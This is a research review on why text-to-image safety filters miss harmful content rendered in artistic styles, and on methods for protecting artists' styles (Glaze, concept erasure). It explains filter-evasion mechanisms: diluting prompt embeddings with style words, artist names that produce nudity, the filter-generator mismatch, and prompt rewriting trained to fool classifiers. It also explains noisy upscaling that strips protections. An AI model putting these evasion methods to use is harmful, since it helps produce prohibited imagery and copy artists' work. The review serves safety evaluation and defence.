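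A stricter reading judges success by the provider's rules, which mostly prohibit particular kinds of content. According to a BBC report from June 2026, republished as Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI's policies prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material. A frightening ship fits none of these categories. Horror posters are a familiar kind of art, so a generator that produces one on request may be working as intended. Kharlapenko and colleagues take the stricter approach, testing only content they consider unambiguously prohibited and counting borderline images as failures.

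The same OpenAI policies also prohibit attempts to bypass safeguards, so someone who searches for styles that defeat a filter may break the rules even if the resulting picture is allowed.

Liu and colleagues move closer to the strict reading when they discuss art. They accept that the boundary between art and prohibited material is often ambiguous, and that an image's classification depends on its content, its context and platform policies as well as its genre. But under their formal definition, an unsafe genre is enough to make an image unsafe. Their classifier is also given only the image, so it can't use the cultural or historical context that they say separates art from prohibited material.

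The choice of definition affects a large part of Liu and colleagues' results. Their published averages imply that about 4,030 of the 6,400 images requested in the main experiment counted as successes, and about 1,260 of those (31%) were gory pictures of harmless subjects. A strict definition would still include the gory pictures that show graphic injuries, but nobody has counted them. The strict definition fits the usual meaning of "jailbreak" better, while the broader one is more useful for estimating how often users might see a disturbing picture. The paper reports harmless and prohibited subjects separately, so readers can apply either definition.

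### Which results have people checked?

Human raters have not systematically checked ModX's success rates. Liu and colleagues omitted human validation because they considered automatic measurement more objective and reproducible, though they accept that human validation could complement their results. Reproducible results can still be wrong, because a classifier can make the same error every time.

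Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several detectors, including one from *ART* that is probably the classifier used for ModX. On DALL·E 3, it found none of the 53 explicit images in the nudity sample. In the violence sample, it found 60% of the violations, but three-quarters of the images it flagged were not explicit violations. If it is the same classifier, ModX's reported rates could be too high or too low, and the gore rates are more likely to be too high than the rates for sexual images.

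Both teams ran SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3, which allows an indirect comparison. Liu and colleagues' classifier counted 8% of their requests for sexual images as successes, while the RISE team found none. That could mean the ModX classifier overcounted successes, but the teams may have used different prompts and tested DALL·E 3 at different times.

Mustafa and colleagues checked at least some results of the ordinary-language attacks by eye. The evidence that artists' names can add nudity to an image is firmer, because Wu and colleagues also compared their safety checker's results with human labels.

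Checking results by hand need not take long. For *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), two people reviewed 100 random samples from an automated attack and agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.82. The researchers also rescored some results with a second detector and got broadly similar success rates. This is weaker evidence because Falconsai developed the second detector, and a Falconsai detector gave a 100% success rate to an attack that produced no real violations.

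For ModX, reviewers could label 200 randomly chosen flagged images to estimate the classifier's precision to within about 7 percentage points. They could also label a sample of unflagged images to estimate how many violations the classifier missed. Because DALL·E 3 has been withdrawn, they would need the original images to check its results.

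## Why do safeguards miss harmful content in an artistic style?

Prompt filters mainly check for prohibited subjects, and most style words are harmless. Image filters are often trained on photographs, so they can make more mistakes on paintings. Both explanations have some support, but only one small experiment has changed the style of unsafe pictures while trying to keep their content the same. Most other studies changed the wording, scene or language of a prompt. They show how safeguards fail in general, and applying their findings to style attacks is partly inference.

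### Why style words rarely trigger a prompt filter

A prompt filter can compare a request with a list of forbidden ideas as well as a list of forbidden words. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the usual method. A text encoder turns the prompt $p$ into an embedding $f(p)$, and the filter blocks the prompt if it lies within a distance $\tau$ of any entry $p^*$ on a list $\mathcal{P}$ of unsafe prompts:

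$$d\big(f(p), f(p^*)\big) < \tau \quad \text{for some } p^* \in \mathcal{P}$$

A style description can increase that distance without changing the subject. Suppose a provider banned lighthouses and blocked any prompt whose similarity to "lighthouse" was above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space and 0 means unrelated. A plain request for a lighthouse scores 0.8, so the filter blocks it. The user then adds a style description with an embedding of the same length, unrelated to both the request and the banned word. The combined embedding is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and its similarity to "lighthouse" is

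$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.57$$

The request now passes, although it is still for a lighthouse. Real encoders don't simply add the parts of a prompt together, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

A filter that compares finished pictures with a list of concepts could have the same problem. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes an earlier attack on Stable Diffusion that got past its filter about half the time by adding unrelated details to the prompt.

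A provider could add style words to its blocklist, but that would block many innocent requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a certain mood word appears in half of the harmful requests and a tenth of the innocent ones. Out of a million requests, the word would appear in 500 harmful ones and 99,900 innocent ones. Banning it would block about 200 innocent requests for every harmful one, even though the word is five times as likely to appear in a harmful request as in an innocent one. We don't have the real figures for any commercial generator.

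Filters also miss harm that has nothing to do with style. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compares culture-specific prompts with control prompts on five open generators. The prompt filter passed 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the controls. With the generators' image filters included, an average of 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts and 88.1% of the controls got through. *CuRSE-Bench* attributes the gap to surface cues that one of the filters can catch, which the control prompts contain more often. An artist's name could get past filters for a similar reason, because recognising the risk takes some knowledge of the artist's work.

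### What response times suggest about DALL·E's filters

Villa and colleagues worked out the order of the filters in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 largely by timing refusals, as Liu and colleagues did with DALL·E 3. An early refusal suggests a check on the text, and a late one suggests a check on the image.

DALL·E 2 refused each of 25 test words within a quarter of a second but took longer to refuse slightly altered versions of them. The researchers inferred that it ran a quick word-list check first and then a slower check, which may have compared embeddings.

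In DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it and can refuse the request. Most refusals came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the typical successful request. In ChatGPT, the researchers could time prompt rewriting and image generation separately. One kind of error message appeared only after the system would normally have made a picture. This is better evidence of an image filter than the total response times that Liu and colleagues collected, though it comes from only 40 errors. The two versions also disagreed on 19 of 84 prompts, so OpenAI had not simply reused the old filters.

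The rewriting can add style that the user didn't request. In one harmless example, a request for a fluffy cat became a description of a cat on a sunny window ledge, with a pale blue curtain and a cosy mood. When the request was harmful, the rewriting tended to make its language milder. Among 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the toxicity score from OpenAI's text moderation tool fell by a median of 84%. Villa and colleagues measured only the text, so the images may not have become milder to the same degree. If the rewriting removes harsh words but keeps the scene, a later check on the text has fewer signs of harm to detect.

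In one study, DALL·E 3's refusals were closely related to explicit wording. It refused 95% of the prompts that a moderation tool flagged and 43% of the others, even though all the prompts came from earlier attacks or were translations of them. The tool may have missed harmful meanings in less common languages, which complicates the comparison. The study did not vary artistic style.

### The filter-generator discrepancy

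A filter checks whether the text of a prompt is unsafe, while the generator uses the same prompt to determine what to draw. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy.

Some of these failures begin in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Some filters replace an unfamiliar word with an "unknown" marker, which discards its spelling. The text encoder in many generators instead breaks the word into fragments, which can preserve some of its meaning.

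The filter and the generator can also differ in how well they handle grammar. A filter based on a language model can usually interpret "a headland with no lighthouse" correctly. CLIP, which many generators use to encode text, is much less sensitive to the word "no", so the picture may well include a lighthouse. Villa and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the language model and the image model in DALL·E 3.

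Li and colleagues express the idea with two quantities. $A_F(x, c)$ is how recognisable a visual concept $c$ is to the filter in prompt $x$, and $A_G(x, c)$ is how recognisable it is to the generator. An attacker wants an altered prompt $x'$ for which

$$A_F(x', c) \ll A_F(x, c) \quad \text{and} \quad A_G(x', c) \approx A_G(x, c)$$

so that the filter loses track of the concept and the generator does not. They tested this with 150 unsafe prompts, 120 of them sexual. The table shows one of their filters in front of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Each figure is a percentage of all the prompts, with one image per prompt in the last two columns.

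| Generator | Passed the filter | Flagged by MHSC | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 75.3% | 18.7% | 30.0% |

The filter made the same decisions each time, yet one classifier measured a success rate on version 1.5 more than twice that on XL. A prompt that causes errors in the filter can also cause errors in the generator. Across six combinations of filter and generator, the attack's average success rate was 29.2% as measured by MHSC and 33.3% by Q16, about 8 and 12 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack in the comparison. The RISE team found that Q16 makes many mistakes, so these rates are rough.

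The experiment altered words and sentences, not styles, but an artist's name can produce the same discrepancy without any alteration. A filter that checks for harmful intentions is unlikely to flag the name, even if the generator associates it with nudes. In the notation above, $A_F$ is low from the start and $A_G$ is high.

This gap may grow as generators get better at interpreting language. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that can generate images, all with their external filters turned off. On long, descriptive unsafe prompts, the Stable Diffusion models produced unsafe images 20% and 28% of the time, while the multimodal models did so 30% to 61% of the time.

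The older design looked safer partly because it often failed to produce a usable picture. Given 50 complicated prompts from an online forum, the two Stable Diffusion models returned garbled images 80% and 66% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the multimodal models. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, these rates hardly changed, so the unsafe words had not caused the garbling.

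Leng and colleagues did not test style descriptions, but many of these are abstract. "Melancholy", for example, does not name anything a model can draw directly, so a model that handles abstract language better will probably follow such a description more fully. A filter that was adequate for a weaker generator might then let more harmful content through.

### Image filters that learned from photographs

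An image filter checks the generated picture, so it depends less on the prompt's wording and may catch what the prompt filter missed. Its accuracy depends partly on distribution shift, the difference between the pictures it was trained on and the pictures it has to judge. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured this with about 10,000 images, half from a large web collection and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The researchers labelled each image as safe or unsafe and tested eight classifiers.

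They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so that a high score requires both. These are the results for sexual images:

| Classifier | Training images | F1 on web images | F1 on AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Not known | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Web | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Web | 0.650 | 0.596 |
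| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

The two classifiers known to have been trained on web images did worse on AI-generated images, and the one trained on AI-generated images did better, as expected under distribution shift. Q16, which was also trained on real images, fits this pattern only partly. Its score for violence fell from 0.693 on real images to 0.612 on AI-generated ones, but its score for shocking content rose from 0.630 to 0.836.

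The web and AI images differ in more than their origin. People labelled 36% of the usable web images unsafe, compared with 44% of the AI images, and F1 tends to rise when more of the images are unsafe. The AI images, which come from Lexica, also have different subjects and layouts.

Qu and colleagues noticed many artistic depictions of nudity and violence among the AI-generated images that classifiers had wrongly passed as safe. In the experiment that comes closest to isolating style, they used Stable Diffusion to turn 40 realistic unsafe images, all of which the classifiers had identified correctly, into oil paintings at six strengths. They also made three versions of each image in a grid layout, which is common among generated pictures. After checking by eye that the content had not changed, they kept 17 originals with their 102 paintings and 51 grids. The three classifiers they tested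 generally made more mistakes as the painted effect got stronger.

This supports the idea that style can hide unsafe content from an image filter, but the test has several weaknesses. The classifiers had identified every original correctly, so their accuracy could only stay the same or fall. Redrawing a picture in any style can also blur it or change small details, and the researchers did not redraw the images as photographs for comparison. The grids caused mistakes too, so any unfamiliar presentation may be enough to cause errors. With 17 originals, one image accounts for about 6 percentage points of accuracy.

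Although the editing method was meant to preserve shapes, 23 of the 40 original images were dropped from the test, apparently because restyling had changed what some of their versions showed.

Another experiment suggests that AI-generated images lie closer than web images to the classifiers' boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". Qu and colleagues took images that a classifier had judged correctly and added faint noise, most of it designed to fool that classifier. Q16 still judged 42% of the web images correctly but only 36% of the AI images. For MultiHeaded, the figures were 51% and 41%, even though it had been trained on AI images. A modest change of style might also push a generated image across the boundary, though nobody has tested that directly.

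### Do newer classifiers make the same mistakes?

More capable classifiers still miss unsafe pictures. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) generated 36,000 unsafe images while varying the harmless parts of the scene. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The researchers then trained a language model on these failures to rewrite new prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. On DALL·E 3, the chance of getting an unsafe image rose from zero to over 50%.

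Xie and colleagues call the cause a "context shift". A classifier that catches a figure in an empty scene may miss the same figure in a crowd. Style can also change everything around a figure, but the 36% covers harmless elements in general, so it can't be attributed to style.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation tools on 1,500 images from five open generators. Eight people labelled the images, and each image received at least four labels. The table gives each tool's recall, and the last column gives the AUC for OpenAI's tool, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

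| | ShieldGemma | Amazon Rekognition | OpenAI | OpenAI's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.1% | 70.7% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| Violence | 37.2% | 63.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 58.5% | 64.9% | 14.9% | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 56.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 31.7% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.47 |

The paper suggests distribution shift as a likely cause, since the tools probably learned mostly from real images. However, the last column suggests other explanations. OpenAI's tool scored a self-harm image higher than a harmless one 95% of the time, but flagged only 15% of the self-harm images because few reached the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. For hate speech and stereotypes, the tool did no better than chance, and it has no specific category for either.

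Distribution shift could still have contributed to these misses by lowering the scores of generated images, but the researchers would have needed to run the same tools on comparable real images to find out. Artistic style probably doesn't explain most of the misses, because the researchers had steered their prompts away from artistic and cinematic descriptions.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues could run a better test with the same data by comparing each tool's recall on realistic and unrealistic images of the same kind of harm. The annotators also rated how realistic each image looked. If distribution shift from photographs is the cause, the tools should miss a larger share of the unrealistic images.

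### Rules that depend on context

A provider may want to allow a nude statue in an art history lesson and block a sexual picture made to humiliate someone. A rule like that depends on purpose as well as content. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's 2022 definition of sexual content, which covered nudity and also anything "otherwise meant to arouse sexual excitement". A classifier can be trained to detect nudity, but a picture's purpose may not be visible in it.

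Newer filters can take some context into account. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image filter that gives reasons for its decisions. In one example, its explanation for an artwork with an exposed figure mentions the long history of nudes in art. That history is relevant, but it doesn't establish why a particular user wants the image.

Attackers can also exploit an exception for art, because style is one of the few signs of artistic purpose that a filter can detect in the image itself, and the user chooses the style. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of prohibited photographs but only 50% of prohibited pictures that look like paintings, because its designers wanted to spare real art. Asking for an oil painting would then raise an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 50%. Removing the exception would close this gap, but the filter would block more work by artists and teachers. Liu and colleagues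 theorize that commercial filters already make allowances of this kind.

People also disagree about what the exception for art should be. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it appears as art, and they chose to judge images by content and intention, whatever their form. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' annotators considered how graphic an image was and what it seemed intended to promote. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for sexual content and for violence but 0.61 for hate speech, where the meaning depends more on cultural context. All eight annotators were Greek, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

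Safety classifiers also differ in how they define unsafe content. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect a generator, compared four classifiers on the same images. The share flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, which the paper attributes to differences in policy, coverage and strictness.

*Going PLACES* (2026) collected images that participants in the Global South considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2, which by default scores only violence, sexual content and dangerous content, rated 55.5% of the images safe. Some of the harms probably fell outside those three categories, but that can't be the whole explanation, because sexually explicit images, which it does score, were the hardest for it to detect.

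A company's written rules also don't reliably predict what its system will do. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibits unsafe political content, while Google's doesn't address it. But when they asked each company's system to edit unsafe political images, OpenAI's allowed 70.4% of the edits and Google's allowed 34.8%.

### When the style comes from a picture

A user can also supply a style as a reference image, with only "use this style" as the text prompt. A filter that checks only text then cannot assess the style. Checking each uploaded picture separately may not help either, since a harmless photograph and a harmless painting could combine into a harmful image.

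Yang and colleagues tested how text instructions and uploaded images each affect what editing systems allow. They paired 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked for a safer picture, and three asked for a more harmful one. Because the instructions were identical, any difference in how often edits to safe and unsafe pictures were allowed had to come from the images. The table shows the share of edits that two of the systems allowed.

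| Uploaded picture | Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Safe | Harmful | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 12.7% | 18.3% |

Both systems depended much more on the text instruction than on the image. A harmful instruction reduced the share of allowed edits to below 20%, whatever the image showed, while an unsafe image with a neutral instruction reduced it by only 14 to 16 percentage points.

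Sexual images were an exception. Across all instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. With hateful images, GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. The researchers think the difference reflects many years of work on detecting nudity. If so, the weakness for other content isn't inherent in image checks.

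The results probably overstate the danger. The "unsafe" pictures included spam and political content, and brightening such a picture may do no harm. The study also checked whether a system returned an edited image, but not whether that image was harmful. Newer products may behave differently, since OpenAI says the safety model for its later image generators checks uploaded images as well as text.

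None of the nine instructions asked for a new style. The systems might well have treated "make this a watercolour" like "adjust the brightness", since both sound harmless, but a change of style alters far more of the picture. The systems treated AI-generated and human-made images almost identically, with differences under 2 percentage points. That comparison doesn't show whether an image's style affects how the systems treat it, because both groups could contain photographs and paintings.

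Users can also introduce a style and its subject in separate messages by editing an image over several turns. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes a task that tests whether a model resists gradual escalation as it makes a picture and then edits it in three further turns. A check on the finished image would still apply, so any weakness in how that check judges paintings becomes more serious.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

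The best-supported explanation is that innocent style words contain nothing for a simple prompt filter to flag. Wu and colleagues got nudity from a prompt that contained only an artist's name, so a prohibited subject in the prompt could not have caused it. Brack and colleagues found many other prompts that would pass a banned-word filter but often produce unsafe images. The explanation is weaker for filters based on large language models, which may associate an artist's name with what the artist painted.

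Distribution shift in image filters ranks second among the explanations. Qu and colleagues' tests on oil paintings provide direct evidence about style, but they used few paintings and the classifiers are old. The result is more believable because Son and colleagues found that CLIP recognises the contents of paintings less often than those of realistic images.

Safeguards also tend to check text more strictly than uploaded images. The evidence for this is larger and better controlled than the evidence for the two explanations above. It ranks third only because nobody has yet shown that it applies to style references or requests to restyle a picture.

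The mismatch between filter and generator comes fourth among the explanations. It is real, but the experiments that showed it changed wording and spelling, not artistic style, and it partly overlaps with the explanation about innocent style words.

The explanation that safeguards are deliberately lenient towards art has the weakest evidence. It rests mainly on a comparison between ModX and SurrogatePrompt, which differed in wording as well as style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of style.

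## Can a model be kept from imitating a protected style?

None of the protections tested so far reliably keeps a model from imitating an artist's style, though several make imitation harder or less accurate. A service can refuse prompts that name the artist, artists can alter their pictures before anyone trains a model on them, and developers can edit a model to weaken what it has learned. All three are limited because it is hard to say where one style ends and another begins.

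### Refusing an artist's name

A service can block artists' names by rejecting prompts that contain them or by deleting the names. This stops the easiest kind of imitation, in which a user names an artist whose work the model saw in training. But users can still describe much of the same look through medium, texture, palette and composition, and blocking those words would also stop many innocent requests.

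In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tried removing references to Van Gogh from prompts before generation. His style still appeared when the prompt described it visually or disguised his name. They show example pictures for only this one very famous painter and give no success rates, so the test shows that such prompts can get around the removal but not how often they do.

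OpenAI designed DALL·E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. In March 2025 it added a similar refusal to the image generator in GPT-4o but still allowed broader studio styles. That distinction is hard to apply when a studio's look comes largely from one living director. OpenAI has since replaced both generators, so these rules may not apply to its current one.

Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. Painting a new harbour scene in someone's manner is usually lawful, but reproducing recognisable parts of one of their pictures may infringe. A rule protecting living artists' styles therefore covers something that copyright doesn't. It also leaves out artists who died recently, although copyright in their works commonly lasts 70 years after death.

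Whether a company may copy pictures to train a model is a separate legal question, and it is closer to what many artists object to. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all artists, for *Glaze*, and a major concern was the use of existing art without permission or payment. The painter Karla Ortiz, who worked with the team, was at the time the lead plaintiff in a class action against AI art companies. A court could restrict the copying of pictures for training without giving anyone ownership of a style.

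### Altering artworks before anyone copies them

Name refusals don't affect people who run an open model on their own computers. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of pictures. Shan and colleagues found that as few as 20 works by one artist could be enough, and that the training took less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

Glaze, which the team released as a free program in March 2023, tries to spoil this training. It first chooses a target style that differs from the artist's own, then uses an image generator to make a copy of the artwork in that style. Next, it calculates small changes to the original that make a model read it as if it were the copy:

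$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < p$$

Here $x$ is the artwork, $\delta$ the changes, $T$ the target style and $\Omega(x,T)$ the restyled copy. $\Phi$ is a network that turns a picture into numerical features, Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and $p$ limits how visible the changes can be. Because the original and the copy show the same subject, they should differ mostly in style.

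With this approach, Glaze does not need a definition of style. The team saw no clear way to define style mathematically, since colour might matter more in Impressionism and shape in Cubism.

To test Glaze, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on artists' work and asked other artists whether the protection had succeeded. For work by current artists, the share answering "successful" or "very successful" was 4.6% without Glaze and 94.3% with it. The share was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the training pictures were protected, and it stayed above 85% when the researchers tried to defeat Glaze by adding noise to the pictures or compressing them.

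However, the raters also counted an imitation as a success for Glaze if its quality was poor. That makes sense for an artist worried about losing commissions, but a clumsy attempt to remove the protection could then count in Glaze's favour. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Glaze resists attempts that leave the picture in good condition.

### How well has Glaze held up?

IMPRESS, an early method for removing the protection, appeared in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied that it had little effect for artists who weren't already famous and well represented in the training data.

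Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures. Raters then compared the resulting imitations with those from a model trained on unprotected pictures.

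The score is the share of judgements that favour the imitation trained on protected art. Perfect protection would give a score near 0%, and useless protection would give 50%, because raters would see no difference. Ten prompts with five raters per comparison produce 50 judgements, so the score would be 40% if 20 of them favoured the imitation trained on protected art.

Glaze 1.1.1 scored 30% before the researchers tried to remove its protection. They calculated that the original Glaze results implied a score of at most 10%, and attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning software and settings. Noisy upscaling, a cleaning method that replaces much of a picture's fine detail with model-generated detail, raised the median score above 40% for all three tools. It worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection to IMPRESS doesn't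 apply to it.

The raters were online workers, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. A score of 50% also doesn't mean an imitation is good, because the model imitated some artists' styles poorly even from unprotected pictures.

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They pointed out that upscaling often damages the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work. They then released version 2.1 with stronger protection. They also rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, comparing Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though they need regular updates.

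The comparison to spam filters works better for an artist's future pictures than for old ones, because an update to Glaze can't change a picture that someone has already downloaded. According to Glaze's website, the tool is not a permanent solution, and it has little or no effect on styles that the base model already knows, such as Van Gogh's.

Another weakness is that anyone can run the protection tools, so an attacker can make any number of protected pictures and study what they have in common. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to train a system that detects and removes the changes the tools make. It recognised 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade, a related tool that corrupts what models learn from scraped art, and raised no false alarms. They report that it also works against Glaze, but the 99.98% applies only to NightShade.

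*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze's changes contain patterns that recur across pictures. This weakness affects many people, since the two tools have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

### Protection varies from picture to picture

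Artists can't tell from an average success rate whether a particular picture is safe to post. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if it reached a score at which five raters judged that about half the imitations had lost the style or become unusable. An imitator could therefore get a usable result about half the time from a picture that only just passed.

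When every artwork got the same method at the same strength, 82% passed on one measure of style. The team's system, PATINA, runs a short trial on each artwork and predicts the weakest treatment that will protect it, which raised the share to 96% with the same average visibility. After noisy upscaling, however, the best single method at full strength protected only 54%.

PATINA can also warn artists, before they post an artwork, that no treatment is likely to protect it from noisy upscaling. Of the artworks for which it predicted this, 33% passed at full strength, compared with 74% of the others. The warnings are far from perfect, but they give an artist some basis for keeping a picture offline.

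Hönig's and Kang's groups both tested protections against imitators who fine-tune a model. Many current services can copy a style from an uploaded picture without fine-tuning, so these results can't show whether the protections would work on those services.

### Erasing a style from the model

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept or style. It usually works by redirection, which means training the model to respond to the unwanted concept as if the user had asked for something else. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write the general objective as

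$$\Delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\Big[D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)\Big]$$

$W$ denotes the original weights and $\Delta$ the edit. $f$ gives the model's behaviour, and $D$ measures the difference between two behaviours. The first term pulls the response to the target $c_t$ towards the original model's response to a replacement $a$, called the anchor. The second term keeps the responses to other concepts, $C_r$, as they were, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

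The two terms conflict when styles share features. Suppose the model's response to the protected style is 10 and its response to the anchor is 0. An edit that lowers the first number by $\delta$ also lowers the response to a neighbouring style by $\delta/2$. With squared differences, training minimises

$$(10-\delta)^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{10}{1+\lambda/4}$$

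At $\lambda = 1$, the edit leaves 2 units of the protected style and removes 4 units of the neighbouring style. At $\lambda = 4$, it leaves 5 units of the protected style and removes 2.5 units of the neighbouring one. If the styles shared nothing, the edit could remove all 10 units of the protected style without affecting its neighbour.

Erasure also protects only the edited model. Anyone who has the original weights can go on using them.

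### Choosing what the model draws instead

The anchor affects both how much of the target remains and what else changes. *SELECT* compared five kinds of anchor on ten objects and characters, including a corgi and the Eiffel Tower. Anchors that overlapped with the target left too much of it behind. Unrelated anchors removed more but did the most damage to other concepts.

The best compromise was a "sibling", a concept in the same category as the target but with different defining features. A sibling for a corgi could be another breed of dog. The sibling is a counterfactual because it specifies what the model should draw if the target didn't exist.

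SELECT automates the choice. A language model proposes siblings, and a second model discards those it associates too strongly with the same words as the target. SELECT then substitutes each remaining sibling for the target in ordinary prompts and uses the one that reads most naturally as the anchor. It adds other good siblings to a list of concepts for the edit to preserve.

This worked very well for objects. Across nine objects, a classifier recognised the target in 98.3% of the original model's pictures, compared with 35.6% after erasure with a general anchor such as "sky" and 0.5% with SELECT, while the classifier still recognised neighbouring concepts 92.5% of the time.

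The results for artists were weaker. The researchers divided 200 artists into a group to erase and a group to keep, and tried SELECT with two existing erasure methods, SPEED and MACE. The table shows how closely the pictures matched the artists' styles, as measured by CLIP.

| | Erased artists | Other artists |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.68 | 29.03 |
| SPEED with "art" as the anchor | 26.93 | 28.63 |
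| SPEED with SELECT | 25.70 | 27.80 |
| MACE with "art" as the anchor | 22.47 | 28.20 |
| MACE with SELECT | 21.82 | 28.06 |

With SPEED, SELECT lowered the score for erased artists by a further 1.23 points, but it also lowered the other artists' scores by 0.83 points. The trade-off was better with MACE, where erased artists' scores fell by a further 0.65 points and other artists' scores by 0.14. The erasure method mattered more than the anchor, since changing from SPEED to MACE lowered the erased artists' scores by about 4 points. A lower score can also mean that the picture is distorted, so these figures may overstate how cleanly the methods removed the styles.

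The artist test also omitted part of SELECT. Because there were so many artists to erase, one artist's siblings could also be on the removal list, so the researchers used a fixed list of artists to preserve. The results therefore show the effect of better anchors, but not of protecting each style's closest neighbours.

### How far does the damage spread?

If a style had a clear boundary, erasing it should mainly affect its closest neighbours. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, by members of the same group, tested this with 50 artist styles and 50 objects. For each one, the researchers chose 24 other concepts, eight near, eight at a middle distance and eight far. For the poster artist Alphonse Mucha, the near group included other ornate poster styles, the middle group visionary watercolours and the far group pop art.

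They generated pictures of all 24 before and after an ordinary erasure, and combined the changes in content and style into a damage score. The table shows how the total damage was divided. The middle figures are 100% minus the other two.

| | Erasing an artist's style | Erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Middle | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| Far | 32.5% | 29.4% |

Each row is close to the 33.3% that an even spread would give, so the damage from erasing a style was almost independent of distance. A second measure of style gave a similar result. A short list of neighbouring styles to preserve would therefore miss most of the styles affected.

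These figures are shares of the damage, so they don't show that distant styles suffered badly. The researchers also chose which styles counted as near or far. If the model groups styles differently, the damage could look evenly spread even though it was concentrated among styles the model treats as similar.

The researchers also looked at where in the model erasure takes effect. They moved 16 parts of an edited model into the original, one at a time, and measured how much each reduced the target. The five most important parts accounted for 66% of the effect for artist styles, 70% for objects and 89% for celebrities. The paper concludes that styles are less compact than objects, but on this measure the difference is small compared with the gap between either and celebrities.

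### Suppressing a style during generation

Because of this spread, the researchers propose leaving the weights alone and weakening the style only when someone requests it. They call this style purification, and their method is CAPE. It compares the model's internal features for three prompts, one with the protected style and the requested subject, one with the same style and another subject, and one with the same subject in another style. It then looks for directions $u$ in the feature space that score highly on

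$$\mathcal{J}(u) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{AA}+\lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u}$$

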